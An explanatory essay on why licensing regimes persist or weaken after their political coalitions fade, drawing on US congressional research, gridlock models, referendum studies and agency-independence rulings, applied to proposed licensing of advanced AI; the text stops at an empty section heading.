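# How long licensing regimes last after their political support weakens, and what this implies for advanced AI

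## What a licensing regime is and how its support can weaken

A licensing regime is a rule that bars an activity without the state's prior permission, together with the body that grants that permission, sets its conditions and can withdraw it. Most countries license drivers, doctors, pharmacies and nuclear power stations. Licensing regimes tend to begin when an accident, a scandal or a lobbying campaign brings together enough legislators, officials, firms, interest groups and voters to pass a law. This supporting coalition eventually breaks up. Some regimes continue for decades afterwards. Legislatures abolish others, let them expire, or leave them on the statute book with hardly anyone to apply them.

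Political scientists and lawyers, many of them writing about the United States Congress, have studied the reasons since at least the 1980s. The question now also matters for artificial intelligence. Smith (2024) noted in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed a bipartisan framework for licensing the most advanced AI models. Anyone who wants such a law needs to consider what would happen to it once its sponsors lost office or interest.

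### Permission in advance

The simplest way to recognise a licensing regime is that an activity stays prohibited until an authority permits it. For example, a person without a driving licence may not drive, and this doesn't change while their application sits unread.

Under the main alternatives to licensing, people can act without waiting for an authority's approval. Registration requires them to tell an authority what they are doing. For example, a dog owner enters the dog on the town's register, and the clerk records it without judging whether the owner is fit to keep a dog. Disclosure requires people to tell the public, as when a biscuit maker prints the ingredients on the packet and leaves shoppers to judge them. In an audit, an outsider checks conduct against a standard, usually after the fact, as an accountant does when going through a sports club's books at the end of the year. Liability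 makes people pay for harm they have caused. If a householder's loose roof tile falls on a parked car, the householder pays for the repair.

Smith thinks the important contrast is between licensing and liability, because liability applies only after the harm has happened. That argument is strongest where the harm would be too large for anyone to pay for, and much weaker where a court can adequately compensate the victims.

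Real regimes mix these instruments, and their names don't reliably show which ones they use. Smith describes licensing as a system in which developers would "register with a government body", which would then require certain practices of them. Whether this is licensing or registration depends on whether the body can refuse developers. A scheme that lists everyone who fills in the form is registration, even if its certificates are labelled "licence". A licensing regime can therefore become a registration regime without any change in the law if officials stop turning anyone down.

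A working regime has six parts:

- a legal basis, which may be a statute or something weaker, such as an executive order that the next president can withdraw alone;
- a scope, often with a threshold, so that the rule catches lorries above a certain weight and leaves small vans alone;
- a licensing body that takes the decisions;
- standards that an applicant has to meet;
- money, from fees or from the public budget;
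- penalties, which include fines and, peculiar to this form of regulation, withdrawal of the licence itself.

Smith would add skilled staff to the list, who are particularly hard to recruit for AI because most machine learning experts work in companies and universities. He also thinks a regime's effectiveness depends as much on how officials carry it out as on its terms. The list matters for durability because an opponent who cannot remove the legal basis can still weaken the regime by changing the threshold, cutting the budget or replacing board members.

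### Three senses of durability

People who call a licensing regime durable may mean that it stays in law, that it stays strict, or that officials keep enforcing it. A regime can last in one of these ways but not in others, as a hypothetical case shows.

Suppose a warehouse fire kills forty people in a small country, and parliament responds with a Fireworks Act that requires anyone storing more than 50 kilograms of fireworks to hold a licence from a new Fireworks Board. The Board requires sprinklers and a gap of 100 metres to the nearest house, and its twenty inspectors visit each of the country's 300 storage sites once a year. Fifteen years later, parliament has not amended the Act, but the Board's new members have cut the gap to 20 metres and accept a signed promise in place of sprinklers. The Board's budget now pays for only two inspectors, who at the old pace will reach each site once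 in ten years. Several dealers have noticed this and no longer apply for licences.

The regime remains in law, but it has lost its strictness and most of its enforcement. It could have lost only one of these. The Board could have kept the 100-metre rule and dismissed the inspectors, which would have left a strict rule that few dealers obeyed. Or it could have reduced the distance to 20 metres and fully enforced it.

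The regime can also become less strict while the Board does nothing. If manufacturers learn to pack twice the explosive force into a kilogram, the 50-kilogram threshold exempts stores that the original parliament would have wanted to cover. In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker (2020) call this policy drift, meaning that a policy's results change because nobody updates its rules to fit new circumstances. They regard it as ubiquitous in American politics, where gridlock makes rules hard to update.

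The gap between law on paper and law in practice also appears in the economist Murray Horn's work on the problems legislators face in striking deals with their supporters. *Murray Horn Revisited* lists doubt that the legislation will last separately from doubt that officials will administer it as intended, so supporters face a risk even if the law is never repealed.

A lasting law is not necessarily a good one. Horn (1995), in *The Political Economy of Public Administration*, gives a reason why legislators want laws to last. Legislators often get what they want from a law early, while the constituents who backed it wait years for their benefits. Constituents who look ahead will want some assurance that those benefits will keep coming, and legislators provide it by protecting the agency from later legislative change. This applies equally to private benefits. Established fireworks dealers who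 want to keep newcomers out of the trade need a lasting law as much as the families living next to the warehouse do. An AI licensing regime that served private interests might also last, and Smith worries that overbroad rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies.

### How support weakens

In *Binding successors*, a review of Horn's book, Hawke observes that much of Horn's argument rests on the distinction between the "enacting coalition", which passed a law, and the "incumbent coalition", which is now in power. The two are the same on the day the law passes. Support weakens as they diverge, which happens in at least four ways.

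The most visible way support can weaken is through an election. Every period of unified government, with one party holding Congress and the presidency, comes to an end, and *A Race for the Regs* (MacDonald and McGrath 2019) examines whether legislators act as if they expect this. In laws passed between 1995 and 2014, Congress was more likely to set agencies a deadline for writing rules when government was unified. Agencies also finished their rules faster under unified government between 1997 and 2014, and a statutory deadline sped them up further. MacDonald and McGrath interpret this as a race to settle policy before power changes hands. The findings are good evidence that legislators expect to be replaced and plan for it, but they don't show whether rules written in a hurry last any longer, because the study measured only deadlines and speed.

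Memory of the original harm fades more slowly, though a regime's own success speeds the fading. If the Fireworks Act works, there are no more fires. After fifteen years, the Act's costs are easy to see in every dealer's accounts, but nobody can point to the fires it prevented. Voters too young to remember the warehouse fire see only the costs. Another fire would revive the memory at once, so this kind of weakening is easier to reverse than it looks.

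Regulated firms can stop supporting a licensing regime. A firm may back licensing at first because customers have lost trust in the whole trade, or because the alternative is a ban. Once trust returns or a ban becomes less likely, the firm has less reason to accept the fees and delays. Losing firms' support weakens a regime more than losing the same number of voters, because firms have money, lawyers and detailed knowledge of how the rules work. Many licence holders never withdraw their support, though, since a licence can also keep competitors out.

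Expert opinion can change too. Economists or engineers may conclude that the danger was smaller than people had thought, or that the licence does little to reduce it. The regime's defenders then lose their best arguments, and the licensing body's staff, who come from the same professions, may lose some of their conviction. Experts may also come to think a regime is far too lax and stop defending it in the hope of something stronger, which can leave it under attack from both sides.

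### Two kinds of drift

Policy can move away from what the enacting coalition wanted in two ways. Bureaucratic drift occurs when an agency's decisions depart from what that coalition wanted. Coalitional drift occurs when a later majority wants something different and policy changes as a result. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011) calls this legislative drift. In the fireworks case, if the Board cut the gap between fireworks and houses from 100 metres to 20 because its officials had grown friendly with the dealers, that was bureaucratic drift. The same cut would be coalitional drift if the Board made it because a new government had appointed members hostile to the Act.

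MacDonald and McGrath trace the idea of bureaucratic drift to articles published in 1987 and 1989 by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Barry Weingast and the economist Roger Noll. They trace coalitional drift to a 1989 article by Horn and the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, and to a 1992 article by Shepsle. Guarding against coalitional drift can make bureaucratic drift worse, since an agency that later politicians cannot control may also escape the control of those who founded it. MacDonald and McGrath add that a new majority can overturn a law but may find it easier to keep the law and redirect the agency through oversight and budgets.

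Bureaucratic drift is possible because, as Gersen explains, agencies often have different aims from the politicians who created them and nearly always know more about the subject. Gersen gives examples of agencies disclaiming power rather than seizing it. The US Food and Drug Administration insisted for many years that it had no authority to regulate tobacco as a drug, then reversed itself. The Environmental Protection Agency denied that it had jurisdiction over greenhouse gases, in a dispute that reached the Supreme Court in 2007. Whether either agency had drifted depends on what the enacting majorities wanted, which is often hard to establish. But the examples show that a regime can become less strict because its agency is reluctant to regulate, and not only because opponents weaken it.

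An agency can break up the coalition that supports it. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) shows this with a small model. Three legislators choose a policy on two scales, such as how much pollution to cut and how far to favour existing plants over new ones. Each legislator has a preferred policy and likes other policies less the further they are from it. Only legislator C, who controls the committee, can propose a bill. The other two, 1 and 2, can only vote for C's bill or for the status quo.

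C does best by proposing the bill closest to C's own favourite point that one colleague will still accept over the status quo. Legislator 1 accepts, and the bill passes by two votes to one. The agency then carries out a different policy, which becomes the new status quo. When C returns with a bill to repair the damage, the bargaining starts from that policy. The best bill C can now pass wins over legislator 2 and differs from the original. It leaves legislator 2 better off than under the first deal, and C and legislator 1 worse off.

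In this example, the original coalition cannot restore its agreement even though no legislator has lost a seat or changed their mind, and all of them can see exactly what the agency is doing. The result holds for a game played once, and McCubbins and colleagues accept that repeated dealings would allow more complicated patterns. Real legislators deal with the same agency year after year and can punish it for departing from the agreement, so the model probably overstates how helpless they are.

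A second version of the model replaces the three legislators with the House, the Senate and the President, each able to block a bill. The agency can put policy anywhere inside the triangle formed by their three favourite points, and at least one of them will prefer the new policy to the original deal and block any correction. The agency's policy may then be more durable than the legislature's original deal.

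### Five fates

A regime that has lost much of its support can go one of five ways:

- It survives, with its text, standards and enforcement close to where they were.
- The legislature rewrites it, keeping the need for permission but changing who needs it, from whom, or on what terms.
- It lapses, because the law carried an end date (a sunset clause) and the legislature passed no renewal.
- The legislature repeals it.
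- It weakens without repeal, as officials cut its money or staff, appoint people who dislike it, hand out waivers or stop enforcing it, or as circumstances outgrow its text.

Gersen cites studies which found that governments often terminate or restructure agencies, and rejects the common assumption that agencies last forever. It would therefore be a mistake to treat survival as the normal outcome. Weakening without repeal is the hardest of the five outcomes to count. A researcher who counted the statutes still in force would include the Fireworks Act, and would have to visit the warehouses to learn that it had weakened.

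## Why repealing a law is harder than passing it

A repeal is itself a law, so anyone who can block a law can block a repeal. Political scientists call each person or body with this power a veto point. In the United States, the veto points include the House of Representatives, the Senate, the president and any large enough minority of senators. Supporters of a new licensing law have to win at every veto point to pass it, but once it is in force, its defenders can stop a repeal by winning at only one.

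### Forty-one defenders in a hundred seats

Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of the 100 votes to go forward, because senators can hold up a bill by refusing to end debate (a filibuster), and it takes 60 votes to overrule them. Suppose the Senate passes a licensing law with 62 votes. A repeal bill also needs 60 votes, so 41 senators can block it. The law's original supporters can therefore lose 21 of their 62 votes and still prevent repeal. If they lose one more, the 60 senators on the other side have enough votes to move a repeal bill forward.

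Forty-one senators can block a law's repeal even if the other 59 want it gone. Absences also help the law's defenders, because the 60 votes needed to end debate are three-fifths of the whole Senate, not of the senators present.

A law that needed 60 Senate votes to pass starts with at least 19 more supporters than the 41 needed to block its repeal. In a chamber that decides by simple majority, the margin can be much smaller, and a law passed by 51 votes to 49 can be repealed if two members change sides. The 60-vote rule makes laws last by making them hard to pass, and it also allows 41 senators who oppose licensing to prevent a licensing regime from being created.

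The Senate's electoral calendar slows repeal further. Only about a third of the seats are up for election every two years, so to cut the 62 supporters to 40 in a single election, opponents would have to take 22 of the 33 or 34 contested seats from supporters. A drop that large would usually take several elections, or many senators changing their minds.

### The gridlock interval

Most disputes over a licensing regime are about how strict it should be, which a count of senators for and against the law doesn't capture. The standard model of such disputes comes from the political scientist Keith Krehbiel. In *Pivotal Politics*, he argues that a bill's fate depends on the vote that lets its supporters end a filibuster or override a presidential veto, rather than the vote that gives them a simple majority. Magazinnik's lecture slides on the book list the facts that such a theory has to explain: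 Congress is often but not always gridlocked, and when it does act, the winning coalitions tend to be large and bipartisan.

In Krehbiel's model, as in the one by McCubbins and colleagues, legislators favour the option closest to their preferred policy, but here they differ on only one dimension. For the Fireworks Act, this could be the required distance between a fireworks store and the nearest house. If the senators are numbered from 1 to 100, starting with the one who wants the shortest distance, senator 41 might want 30 metres, the senators in the middle might want 40, and senator 60 might want 60.

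A bill to shorten the distance needs the votes of senators 1 to 60, so it fails without senator 60. A bill to lengthen it needs senators 41 to 100, so it fails without senator 41. Krehbiel calls these two senators pivots. If the law already requires between 30 and 60 metres, a range called the gridlock interval, no bill can pass, because senator 60 would vote against a shorter distance and senator 41 against a longer one.

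A law outside the interval will change, though not always to what the middle of the chamber wants. According to *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012), if the existing law, *s*, is greater than the upper pivot's preferred policy, *r*, the new law will be either 2*r* − *s* or the policy the middle of the chamber prefers, *m*, whichever is larger. The pivot will accept nothing lower than 2*r* − *s*, which is as far below *r* as the existing law is above it.

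If the current law is 100 metres, senator 60 would accept anything down to 20, so the senators in the middle of the chamber get the 40 metres they want. If the current law is 70 metres, senator 60 would accept nothing below 50, so the new law is 50. An extreme law is therefore more likely to be weakened than a moderately strict one, and by a larger amount.

Repeal can fail even where a rewrite would succeed. Repeal would reduce the required distance to zero. Senator 60 wants 60 metres, which is closer to the existing 100 metres than to zero, and so votes against repeal. Every senator who wants less than 50 metres would vote for it, including those in the middle, so a majority would prefer no rule to the existing one. The repeal still fails, while a bill to cut the distance to 40 metres passes easily. Repeal becomes likely only if senator 60 wants hardly any regulation.

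A president who supports the law can veto its repeal, which raises the threshold again. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which is 67 of 100 senators and 290 of 435 representatives if everyone votes. The licensing law that passed the Senate with 62 votes would then survive as long as either 34 senators or 146 representatives voted to keep it.

On the fireworks scale, suppose senator 67 wants 70 metres and the president wants 80. The top of the gridlock interval moves from 60 metres to 70. If the president wanted 65, the top would be 65, since a bill the president is willing to sign doesn't need an override. Now suppose a law of 68 metres is in force, and a president who wants 20 metres replaces the one who wanted 80, while the Senate's membership stays the same. The top of the interval goes back to 60, so the law is no longer protected and the Senate can cut the distance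 to 52.

A party can win the presidency and both chambers of Congress and still be unable to repeal a law it campaigned against. Krehbiel (1996) concludes in *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* that supermajority rules predictably produce gridlock whether government is unified or divided.

Empirical tests give Krehbiel's model mixed support. In *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94*, Howell, Adler and colleagues sorted all 17,663 public laws from those years by significance and found that Congress produced fewer landmark laws when government was divided. Party control therefore seems to matter more than Krehbiel allows. *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws* (2017) acknowledges that the model's main prediction, that a wider gridlock interval means fewer laws, had found little support. The study then separated landmark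 laws that turned on ideology from those that didn't, and got results that fit the prediction. This division is sensible because the model is about ideology, but it came after simpler tests had found little support. These studies also count new laws rather than track which old ones survive. The model's voting arithmetic holds wherever the rules apply, but it is a weaker guide to how often legislators will try to change a law.

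### Why the rule also blocks repairs

The gridlock that makes a law hard to repeal also makes it hard for its supporters to update. Callander and Krehbiel model this over two periods. Between the periods, changing circumstances shift the law's results by a fixed amount, up or down with equal probability. Whichever way the results shift, one of the pivotal legislators gains and refuses to vote for a correction. Because the legislators dislike uncertainty, they would all have been better off agreeing beforehand to reverse any shift, but none of them can be trusted to keep that promise after a shift in their favor.

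In Callander and Krehbiel's model, legislators get around this by giving an agency the power to adjust the policy. The agency keeps results steady, and legislators who later regret the arrangement can't take the power back because they lack the necessary supermajority.

Legislators will delegate to an agency only if they like what it will do. In the paper's example, the lower pivot wants 0, the upper pivot wants 2, the existing law gives 1.5, and the shift is 0.5 in either direction. A legislator's loss in each period is the square of the distance between the result and what that legislator wants. If the law stays fixed, the lower pivot loses 2.25 in the first period and an expected 2.5 in the second, or 4.75 in total. The same pivot would lose 2*a*² under an agency that held the result at *a* in both periods, which is less than 4.75 if *a* is below about 1.54. The same calculation for the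 upper pivot gives a lower limit of about 1.39. The legislature will therefore delegate only to an agency whose preferred result is between 1.39 and 1.54, very close to the 1.5 that the law already gives.

This helps explain why a legislature might give a licensing agency wide discretion, and why that discretion can outlast the agreement behind it. But the model depends on the agency having the same goals in both periods. A president who can replace the agency's leaders can change those goals without asking Congress to withdraw any of the agency's discretion.

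### Ways around the 60 votes

Two procedures let a simple majority of the Senate undo part of a regime. The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 created one of them, budget reconciliation, which limits Senate debate on certain budget bills to 20 hours and so prevents a filibuster. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that has no effect on the budget, or whose budget effect is merely incidental to its real purpose, and keeping that provision then takes 60 votes.

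A majority can therefore use reconciliation to change a regime's fees or taxes, but would struggle to repeal the licence requirement. Congress ran into this limit in 2017 over the Affordable Care Act, which required most Americans to have health insurance and charged a tax penalty to those who didn't. Republicans used reconciliation to cut the penalty to zero but left the requirement on the statute book. The same technique could leave a licensing regime with a licence requirement but no financial penalty for ignoring it.

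The Congressional Review Act of 1996 applies to rules written by agencies, not to statutes. Agencies must send new rules to Congress, and for roughly 60 days of session the Senate can vote to cancel a rule without facing a filibuster. The president must sign the cancellation or Congress must override a veto. Presidents seldom want to cancel their own administration's rules, so the Act is most useful just after the White House changes party, when a new Congress can cancel rules from the last months of the previous one. Congress had cancelled only one rule under the Act before 2017, on workplace ergonomics, and then cancelled 16 in 2017 and 2018.

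The Act therefore threatens a licensing regime's newest standards, but not its statute or older standards. A cancellation is also hard to reverse, because the agency may not reissue the rule in substantially the same form unless a new law allows it, and the regime's supporters are now the ones who need 60 votes. This gives agencies a good reason to finish their rules early, which fits the race to regulate that MacDonald and McGrath found.

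The 60-vote threshold is a Senate rule that a majority can remove. Majorities removed it for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017, and they could do the same for legislation. Forty-one senators can therefore block a repeal only while the majority cares more about keeping the rule than about passing the repeal.

In a parliamentary system, the government normally has a majority in the main chamber, which is enough to pass or repeal an ordinary law. The licensing law with 62 supporters out of 100 would be in danger once that number fell below 50, which can happen in a single election because members usually vote with their party. In Britain, a new government took office in May 2010, and by December Parliament had repealed the Identity Cards Act 2006. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but can't stop them. Coalition governments are slower, since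 each partner may be able to block a repeal. Still, a licensing regime in a parliamentary country depends much more on whether the next government wants to keep it or has more urgent priorities than repealing it.

In any legislature, an expiry date shifts the burden of assembling a majority from the regime's opponents, who would otherwise need one to repeal it, to its supporters, who need one to renew it. The opponents then only have to block renewal.

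### What happens after a close vote

In a November 2023 paper, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff investigated how often policies last by tracing the history of more than 800 US state policies that had gone to close referendums since 1900. In the abstract (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, 2023), he describes the paper as the first systematic evidence on whether a vote affects which policies are in place decades later.

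Freitas-Groff looked only at referendums that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Popular policies are more likely both to pass and to last, so comparing all successful proposals with all failed ones would have been misleading. Whether a proposal gets 50.3% or 49.7% of the vote depends largely on luck, such as the weather on polling day, so narrow winners and narrow losers should otherwise be very similar. If their later histories differ sharply, the vote itself is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, because researchers look for a sudden jump in outcomes at the threshold.

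Passing a referendum made the policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be operating 20, 40 or even 100 years later. *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a short Stanford IRISS profile of the research, notes that the result held across a wide range of topics and political contexts.

The 40 points are the gap between two groups, not a survival rate. After a century, just under 80% of the proposals that narrowly passed were in place, and so were just under 40% of those that narrowly failed, having passed at a later attempt. The gap is large partly because few of the winners disappeared and partly because most of the losers were never revived.

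*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill and Lang, 2023) found a similar pattern using the same design on a single subject, local referendums about land conservation. Municipalities where a proposal barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums, and to pass about 0.28 more, than those where one barely passed. Supporters who lose do try again, but their later wins make up for only part of the original loss.

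Freitas-Groff attributes the persistence of policies to falling interest after a vote, and gives veto points little role. Referendums tend to happen when interest in a policy is unusually high. Afterwards people turn to other things, and the result stands because hardly anyone is working to change it. In support of this, policies that had attracted more news coverage before the campaign, or that affected more people directly, persisted somewhat less. There was no sign that policies lasted by winning people over.

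The results also varied little with how hard it is to get a proposal onto a state's ballot, and most state legislatures have nothing like the Senate's 60-vote threshold. Both facts are evidence against the view that voting rules explain most of the persistence. A repeal needs people who will campaign for it for years as well as enough votes, and the shortage of such people keeps laws in place even where voting rules don't protect them.

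The finding is strongest for proposals that could have gone either way, which are the kind the study measured. A licensing law that passes after a disaster may win by a wide margin. In a later version of the paper, Freitas-Groff added a simulation in which the effect of passing a proposal, measured 100 years later, was about a quarter smaller for proposals with more than 55% support, since popular proposals would probably have passed eventually anyway. An easy victory may therefore make less long-run difference than a narrow one, even though the law is no less secure.

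The result may not apply to licensing for two other reasons. The referendums covered many kinds of policy, and too few concerned any one subject, such as pollution control, to show whether the result differs by subject. Some states also protect measures that voters have approved. In California, for example, the legislature generally can't amend a voter initiative without voters' approval.

The study's most important limit is that it records only whether some version of a policy is in place, so it would count even the weakened Fireworks Act as a success. In a much smaller sample from Congress, Freitas-Groff found a broadly similar pattern, except that proposals that failed often passed later in a weaker form. He also found signs that policies persist less when legislators can adjust them by degrees, as they can with taxes. Legislators can adjust a licensing regime in the same way.

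### When Congress changes hands

Federal programmes, however, have been vulnerable to coalitional drift. *After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, examined 2,059 programmes from 1971 to 2003. It found that a programme's survival and spending depended on how far the partisan make-up of Congress had changed since the programme began, with greater change putting the programme in more danger.

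This comparison isolates cause and effect less well than Freitas-Groff's. Whether a programme faces a friendly or hostile Congress isn't close to random, and the elections that change Congress often come with a recession or a new president, either of which could also affect the programme. But the comparison comes closer to measuring what happens to a regime when its supporters lose power.

In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) ask why Congress strengthens or weakens some significant laws soon after passage and leaves others unchanged. They argue that the difference depends partly on conditions when a law passed, particularly whether government was divided and how far apart the House and Senate were ideologically. If they are right, two licensing laws that face the same hostile Congress may have different prospects because of how their sponsors put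 them together. However, the study counts all amendments, including those a law's supporters wanted, and a licensing law that Congress has amended many times may be stricter than the original.

Much of the apparent disagreement among these studies arises because they count different things. Suppose Congress creates a licensing programme, amends its standards six years later and halves its budget after ten. Freitas-Groff would count the policy as still in place. Maltzman and Shipan would count the original bargain as changed, and Berry, Burden and Howell would count the programme as surviving with less money.

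Freitas-Groff estimates how much difference passing a policy makes on average, while Berry, Burden and Howell explain why some programmes are less likely to survive than others. The findings are compatible, because most laws could last for decades even if those whose sponsors had lost the most seats were several times more likely to end than the rest.

The evidence on why policies last conflicts in some places. If they last because nobody is paying attention, a change in the party balance shouldn't matter much, but for federal programmes it did. The most likely explanation, though none of these studies tests it, is that most federal programmes need Congress to fund them every year, so their reversion point, the rule that applies if no new law passes, is no money. Legislators have to consider these programmes in each annual budget, and those who dislike one can try to cut it without needing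 60 votes for a repeal. A state ban or licensing requirement stays in force when the legislature does nothing, so it can go unnoticed for decades.

In a licensing regime, the duty to hold a licence is set by statute, and 41 senators can block its repeal indefinitely. But the inspectors and examiners who enforce that duty depend on a budget that Congress votes on every year, unless fees pay for them.

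## Protecting the agency, and weakening it without repeal

Forty-one senators can block the repeal of a licensing law, but they can't choose the people who apply it. A new president can appoint officials who dislike the law, and a new majority in Congress can cut the licensing agency's budget. Legislators who expect to lose power therefore try to make the agency harder for their successors to control, although this also reduces their own control over it.

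### The price of independence

Horn and Shepsle set out this trade-off in a 1989 *Virginia Law Review* article replying to McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, who had asked how legislators can stop an agency from departing from their deal. Horn and Shepsle pointed out that an agency that obeys today's legislators will also obey tomorrow's. Tight control therefore limits bureaucratic drift but exposes the deal to coalitional drift, and independence does the reverse.

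Which danger is worse depends on how long the founders expect to stay in power. Suppose the majority that passed the Fireworks Act wants 100 metres between a store and the nearest house, and the opposition wants 20. The majority could let a ministry set the distance, and the ministry would apply whatever the government of the day preferred. Or it could create an independent board of engineers, who think 70 metres is enough and would keep to that under any government.

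Over twelve years, the board falls short of what the founders want by 30 metres a year, or 360 metres in total. If the founders lose power after four years, the ministry falls short by 80 metres in each of the remaining eight, or 640 in total, so the board is the better choice. If they lose power after ten years, the ministry's total is only 160, so the ministry is better. The two totals are equal if the founders lose power after seven and a half years. A coalition should therefore give up control of the agency only if it expects to lose power early.

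The calculation assumes that the founders know what the engineers think and that the board will stay independent. Some evidence suggests that legislators look ahead in this way. *Delegation and Discretion in Anticipation of Coalitional Drift* (2009) examined US trade laws from 1890 to 1990 and found that Congress altered agencies' discretion before party control changed. This evidence covers only trade, and Congress may behave differently when it sets up a licensing body.

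The statutory deadlines that MacDonald and McGrath studied partly resolve the trade-off, because they let the enacting coalition settle the first set of rules before it loses power, but they don't stop its successors from writing new ones.

### Whom each device protects against

Fixed terms keep a new president from replacing all of a board's members at once. The five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, serve staggered terms of seven years. A president who waits for those terms to run out fills about three seats in four years. Terms give little protection if the president can dismiss members early, so the FTC's founding statute of 1914 allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Neither the terms nor the limits on dismissal protect the agency from Congress, which can rewrite the statute or abolish the agency.

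A board also protects its founders against a single bad appointment. No more than three FTC commissioners may belong to one party, so the other party normally has members inside the agency who can object in public. But a board decides more slowly than a single head would, and with an empty seat it can split evenly and decide nothing.

Fees partly protect an agency from the legislators who vote on annual spending, but Congress often limits how much of its fee income an agency may spend. Congress can also cut funding that comes from outside the annual budget. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve, and in July 2025 Congress used budget reconciliation to cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half. Fees also make an agency depend on its licence holders, who may object to paying for strict inspections.

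Detailed statutory duties protect the founders against the agency itself. If the Fireworks Act specifies 100 metres, a board that has grown friendly with the dealers can't lawfully accept 20. Court review helps enforce these duties by letting the families next to a warehouse sue a board that ignores the Act. But dealers can also sue a strict board, and they can usually afford better lawyers.

### Opponents help to design the agency

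The political scientist Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that a law's opponents also shape the agency it creates. Supporters rarely have enough votes to pass a law alone, so they must bargain. Opponents who can't stop the law will ask for an agency that works badly, with slow procedures, divided authority and many opportunities to sue. Supporters also add restrictions because they fear what a future government would do with a flexible agency. Moe thought that nobody trying to do the job well would design the resulting agency.

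One of his cases was the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. Trade unions wanted the Labor Department, which they trusted, to run workplace safety, while employers and the Nixon administration wanted to keep power away from the department. The compromise gave the Labor Department the job of writing and enforcing rules, placed research in another department, and created a separate commission to hear employers' appeals.

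Moe's evidence comes from case studies, and it is often hard to tell whether a provision was meant to sabotage an agency or simply to make its procedures fair. An employer who faces a fine has a good claim to an independent hearing, whatever the legislators' motives for providing it. But if Moe is right, some licensing regimes are weak from the start, and the Senate's 60-vote threshold makes those weaknesses as hard to change as the rest of the statute.

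### How long agencies and executive orders last

David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62% of the US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the end of that period. Political turnover was one of the main causes, as agencies were more likely to end once opponents of the people who had created them came to power.

This contradicted Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which found that 148 of 175 federal organisations (85%) that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973. Kaufman's sample excluded organisations that had failed before 1923, and many of those it included were already old. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, so his figures include those that failed early.

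Kaufman and Lewis also disagree about what counts as an ending. Kaufman was willing to treat an organisation as the same one after its name and parent department changed, where a stricter count could record one agency ending and another beginning. In 2002, for example, Congress moved the bureau that licenses gun dealers from the Treasury to the Justice Department and added "Explosives" to its name. A researcher could defend either description, but gun dealers needed a federal licence before and after the change. Lewis's 62% is therefore a poor guide to how often licensing requirements end.

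Lewis returned to the data in a 2004 article and found that agencies more insulated from the president lasted longer. This is the best evidence that the protective devices work. It may overstate their effect, because a coalition strong enough to win independence for its agency is probably also strong enough to defend it later.

Some regimes have no statute to protect them. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature. This matters for bodies such as the US government's AI testing centre, which began in 2023 without a statute of its own. Sharece Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017) examines orders from 1937 to 2013 and finds that how long an order lasts depends on both its features at signing and later political changes. Many orders outlive the president who issued them, but a large number deal with routine matters that no successor has a reason to revisit.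 An order that made large companies wait for permission would attract much more attention.

### The president can now dismiss commissioners

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of the faults for which the statute allowed dismissal. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld FTC commissioners' protection against dismissal.

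The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The FTC exercises it by writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing companies. A federal licensing board would do much the same, so a new statute probably could not protect its members from dismissal either.

The ruling covers only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies without cause. These agencies include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where Trump had already dismissed a member in 2025. Gillian Metzger, a law professor, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) she was struck that the Court made no exception for the rules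 that protect ordinary civil servants from arbitrary dismissal.

On the same day, however, the Court voted five to four to keep Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in office while her case against dismissal continues, as Ballotpedia reported. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that ruling as narrow, based on the administration's failure to let her argue her case. The majority in *Slaughter* had linked the Federal Reserve's possible exemption to the history of early American national banks, a history that a licensing board does not share.

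An agency that loses this protection continues to exist and keeps its powers. In earlier cases, the Court struck down the limit on dismissal and left the rest of the statute in force. The dissenting justices objected that Congress had cared a great deal about independence when it created these agencies. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, still doubted that Congress would have given the agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them.

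He also thought Congress would struggle to take that power back. A simple majority may have been enough to grant it, but a president who wants to keep it can veto any bill that removes it. Gorsuch called this a ratchet. It makes a licensing statute even harder to repeal, while the regime's strictness can still change with each president.

*Slaughter* weakens only some of the protective devices. A fixed term still sets the date by which a member must leave or be reappointed, but the president can end it sooner. A limit on how many members may come from one party doesn't force the president to fill the other party's seats, and the FTC had only two commissioners when the Court ruled. Fees, detailed duties and court review work as before.

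The Congressional Research Service suggests other measures that Congress could still use, such as requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members) for any decision, or a supermajority vote so that at least one member from the other party had to agree. The Senate could then pressure the president by refusing to confirm new members. But these rules can also stop an agency from working. If a five-member licensing board needed four votes to act, a president could stop it from acting by dismissing two members. Nobody could then get a licence, which would help a president who wanted to stop the activity but hinder one who wanted more of it.

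### Courts now decide what unclear words mean

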